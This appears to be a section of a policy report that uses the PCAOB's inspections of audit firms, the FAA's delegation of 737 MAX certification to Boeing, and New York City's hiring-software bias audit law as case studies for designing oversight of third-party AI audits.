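The PCAOB inspects the largest auditors of public companies every year and the rest at least every three years. It chooses most of the audits it reviews by risk and a few at random. Inspectors read the auditor's working papers and question the people who did the audit. They mainly check whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion when it signed. If not, the audit goes into Part I.A of the inspection report. The firm has 30 days to challenge a draft before the PCAOB publishes the final version. Findings about a firm's general quality controls can stay private.

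Each rate below is the share of inspected audits with a Part I.A deficiency. The rates come from Thomson Reuters' *Audit Deficiency Rate Drops in 2024 in Sign of Improvement* and two later articles, *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* and *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*. The Big Four are Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers, whose clients make up about 80% of the American stock market by value.

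| Inspection year | Big Four | All inspected firms |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 12% | 29% |
| 2021 | 16% | 34% |
| 2022 | 26% | 40% |
| 2023 | 26% | 46% |
| 2024 | 20% | 39% |
| 2025 | 8% | – |

The next two firms by size, BDO and Grant Thornton, had rates of 34% and 33% in 2025. Inspectors also found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits they selected that year, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

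A deficient audit does not mean the company's accounts were wrong. The Center for Audit Quality, the audit profession's own body, points out in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* that only one of the 312 audits reviewed in 2025 led a company to correct its accounts. Inspectors look for risky audits, so the deficiency rates probably overstate the problem among audits in general. But an auditor who signs without enough evidence gives investors little reason to trust the accounts, even if they are correct.

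The fall to 8% has made some people suspicious. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) puts the odds of such a large drop happening by chance at about 1 in 14,000. Ernst & Young's rate fell from 37% in 2023 to 28% and then 5%. When the PCAOB reported the previous, smaller improvement in March 2025, it also published a staff study, but it published none this time. The dates on the four inspection reports also span nine weeks, whereas the previous year's reports all had the same date. The post suggests that the board or the SEC removed findings after firms objected, but describes this as speculation.

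The calculation suggests that luck is unlikely to explain the lower rate, but it doesn't show whether the cause was better audits, more lenient inspections or a change in which audits the inspectors chose.

Pressure on the PCAOB's inspectors is a concern. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed that part. The SEC has since replaced all but one member of the PCAOB's board, cut its budget and made it reduce its staff. One large law firm told clients there had "never been a better time" to challenge the PCAOB's findings. The PCAOB still inspects audits and publishes reports, most recently on the six largest audit firms in August 2026.

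A similar overseer could be useful in AI even while experts disagree about how to measure danger. Its inspectors could check whether an auditor ran the tests in its report, whether the safeguards were off during those tests, and whether the evidence supported the conclusion. California's agency will not automatically receive the audit reports it would need for this. PCAOB inspectors judge audits against detailed professional standards, which AI auditors do not yet have, so an AI overseer would often have to decide for itself how much evidence was enough.

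An overseer of AI audits would have much less informative statistics than the PCAOB, which looked at 64 audits at each Big Four firm. If five AI developers each had one audit a year, the overseer could inspect all five, but a drop from two deficient audits to one would be too small to show that auditing had improved. The overseer would also find it hard to punish a bad auditor. Andersen's collapse left large companies with four major firms to choose from, and a regulator would hesitate to close another. AI has so few expert evaluators that an overseer would have this problem from the start.

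### The Boeing 737 MAX: what happens when a regulator delegates?

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to approve the design of every American airliner. It does not have enough engineers to check everything, so it authorizes some of the manufacturers' employees to check on its behalf. Under a program called Organization Designation Authorization, Boeing selected and managed these employees, paid their salaries and decided their promotions. Boeing had about 1,500 of them, and an FAA office with a few dozen staff oversaw their work.

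The 737 MAX entered service in 2017. Two crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high.

After an 18-month investigation, Democratic staff in the House of Representatives blamed Boeing's technical assumptions, its managers' lack of openness, and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA", as quoted in the House Transportation Committee's *Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report on Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

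Much of the trouble began with how Boeing described MCAS. The report, as quoted by Good Morning America, says Boeing failed to classify MCAS as safety-critical and played down its novelty "in order to avoid greater FAA scrutiny" and extra pilot training. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if the MAX required simulator training, so it had a financial motive to avoid that requirement.

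In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and called the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds. Several Boeing employees authorized to act for the FAA knew about the test, but none told the agency.

Boeing later made MCAS more powerful and extended it to low speeds. The FAA staff who decided what pilots needed to learn did not know about the extension, and let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived those staff.

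Delegation meant that the people best placed to warn the FAA worked for Boeing, though the FAA might also have believed a company that lied to it if it had done all the checking itself. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of Boeing's authorized employees reported undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. CBS News' *House panel blasts Boeing and FAA over fatal 737 Max crashes* reports that several engineers and test pilots had raised concerns about the system, but Boeing never fixed the problems. The FAA had found that the plane complied with its standards, though investigators called it "demonstratively unsafe".

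Others thought the House investigators went too far. According to FreightWaves' *Experts' review defends FAA certification process that approved 737 MAX*, a committee of five experts found the certification process effective. Sam Graves, the senior Republican on the House committee, said this disproved the claim that the system was broken. The experts still recommended reforms and considered some certification assumptions outdated. These findings are compatible with the crashes, because a process can work well for familiar designs, as the safety record of American airlines suggests, and still fail when a manufacturer adds something new and calls it a minor change.

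The House Transportation Committee (2020) took up a reform bill that September, and Congress passed a law in December. The law still lets manufacturers' employees act for the FAA, but the FAA now approves each of them at large manufacturers, and they can contact FAA staff directly. Manufacturers must disclose more about safety-critical systems and can face penalties for pressuring these employees. The FAA must also review a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates certain safety assessments.

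In February 2024, an expert panel set up under the law reported that Boeing had reduced but not eliminated the opportunities for retaliation against these employees.

No AI regulator formally lets a developer's employees approve models on the regulator's behalf, but current laws leave developers with similar influence over what officials look at. OpenAI decides whether a model has reached its Critical threshold, for instance, just as Boeing decided how to describe MCAS. A company that classifies or describes its own product can affect how much that product is checked. A regulator would need enough experts of its own to recognize when the company is wrong, and CAISI may not have the money to hire them.

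Delegation is riskier in AI because there are no agreed measurements. The FAA had decades of standards and accident data but still accepted an assumption about pilots that one of Boeing's own tests contradicted. Officials overseeing AI would have even less to compare a developer's judgment with. Like AI, the airliner industry has few developers. Boeing is the only American maker of large airliners, so the FAA could not favor a safer domestic rival, and any long delay would affect thousands of jobs. A government that saw its leading AI developers as national assets would face the same pressure.

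The rule on direct contact would be fairly easy to copy. Apollo's terms at OpenAI do not allow such contact, but a law could let any employee with safety information speak privately to the assessor or the regulator.

### New York's hiring law: does a legal duty produce audits?

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to get an independent bias audit every year for certain software that helps them choose whom to hire or promote. The auditor compares how often the software selects people of different sexes, races and ethnic groups. If it selects 50% of men and 35% of women, women have an "impact ratio" of 0.7. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants that it uses the software. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a bad result and keep using the software.

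*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 of them, just under 5%. Only 13 had posted the notice for applicants.

These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used such software, and others may have decided that the law did not cover them, because it applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's rules say a tool does this only if the employer relies on it alone, gives its output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human decision. An employer that gives the software's score and an interview equal weight could therefore conclude that it needs no audit. Employers decide this privately, so an outsider who finds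 no audit on an employer's website cannot tell whether it needed one.

Some employers may also have had an audit and kept it private, since a poor result could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination. Consumer Reports' *New Research* quotes the researchers' suggestion that lawyers may consider ignoring the law "less risky" than publishing such evidence. If employers are withholding poor results, the audits on their websites will look better than the typical audit. The same legal risk could discourage AI developers from buying a voluntary audit under SB 813, although New York's employers were legally required to have one.

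The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces that duty and can seek up to $1,500 per violation per day, so one violation lasting a year could cost an employer almost $550,000. But the department relied on complaints, and applicants may not know why an employer rejected them. In a December 2025 review, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the department's first two years of enforcement "ineffective". When the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's hotline to ask about hiring software, 75% of the calls never reached the department.

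The department also missed faults in the material it did examine. It found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, where the Comptroller found at least 17 potential problems. City officials had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations and promised better training and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the software.

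Illinois should avoid part of this problem when its compulsory audits of AI developers begin in 2028. New York's law applies to an unknown number of employers, but only a few developers will exceed the Illinois revenue threshold, so a journalist could quickly list them and notice if a report was missing. Developers must also send their reports to the attorney general, so officials will not have to search websites or wait for complaints.

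Judging the reports will be harder in Illinois than in New York. An impact ratio is simple arithmetic, but city officials still missed most of the potential faults the Comptroller found. Illinois officials may have to decide whether an auditor had good grounds to accept a developer's safeguards against biological weapons. Without specialists to advise them, they might check little more than whether the report arrived on time.
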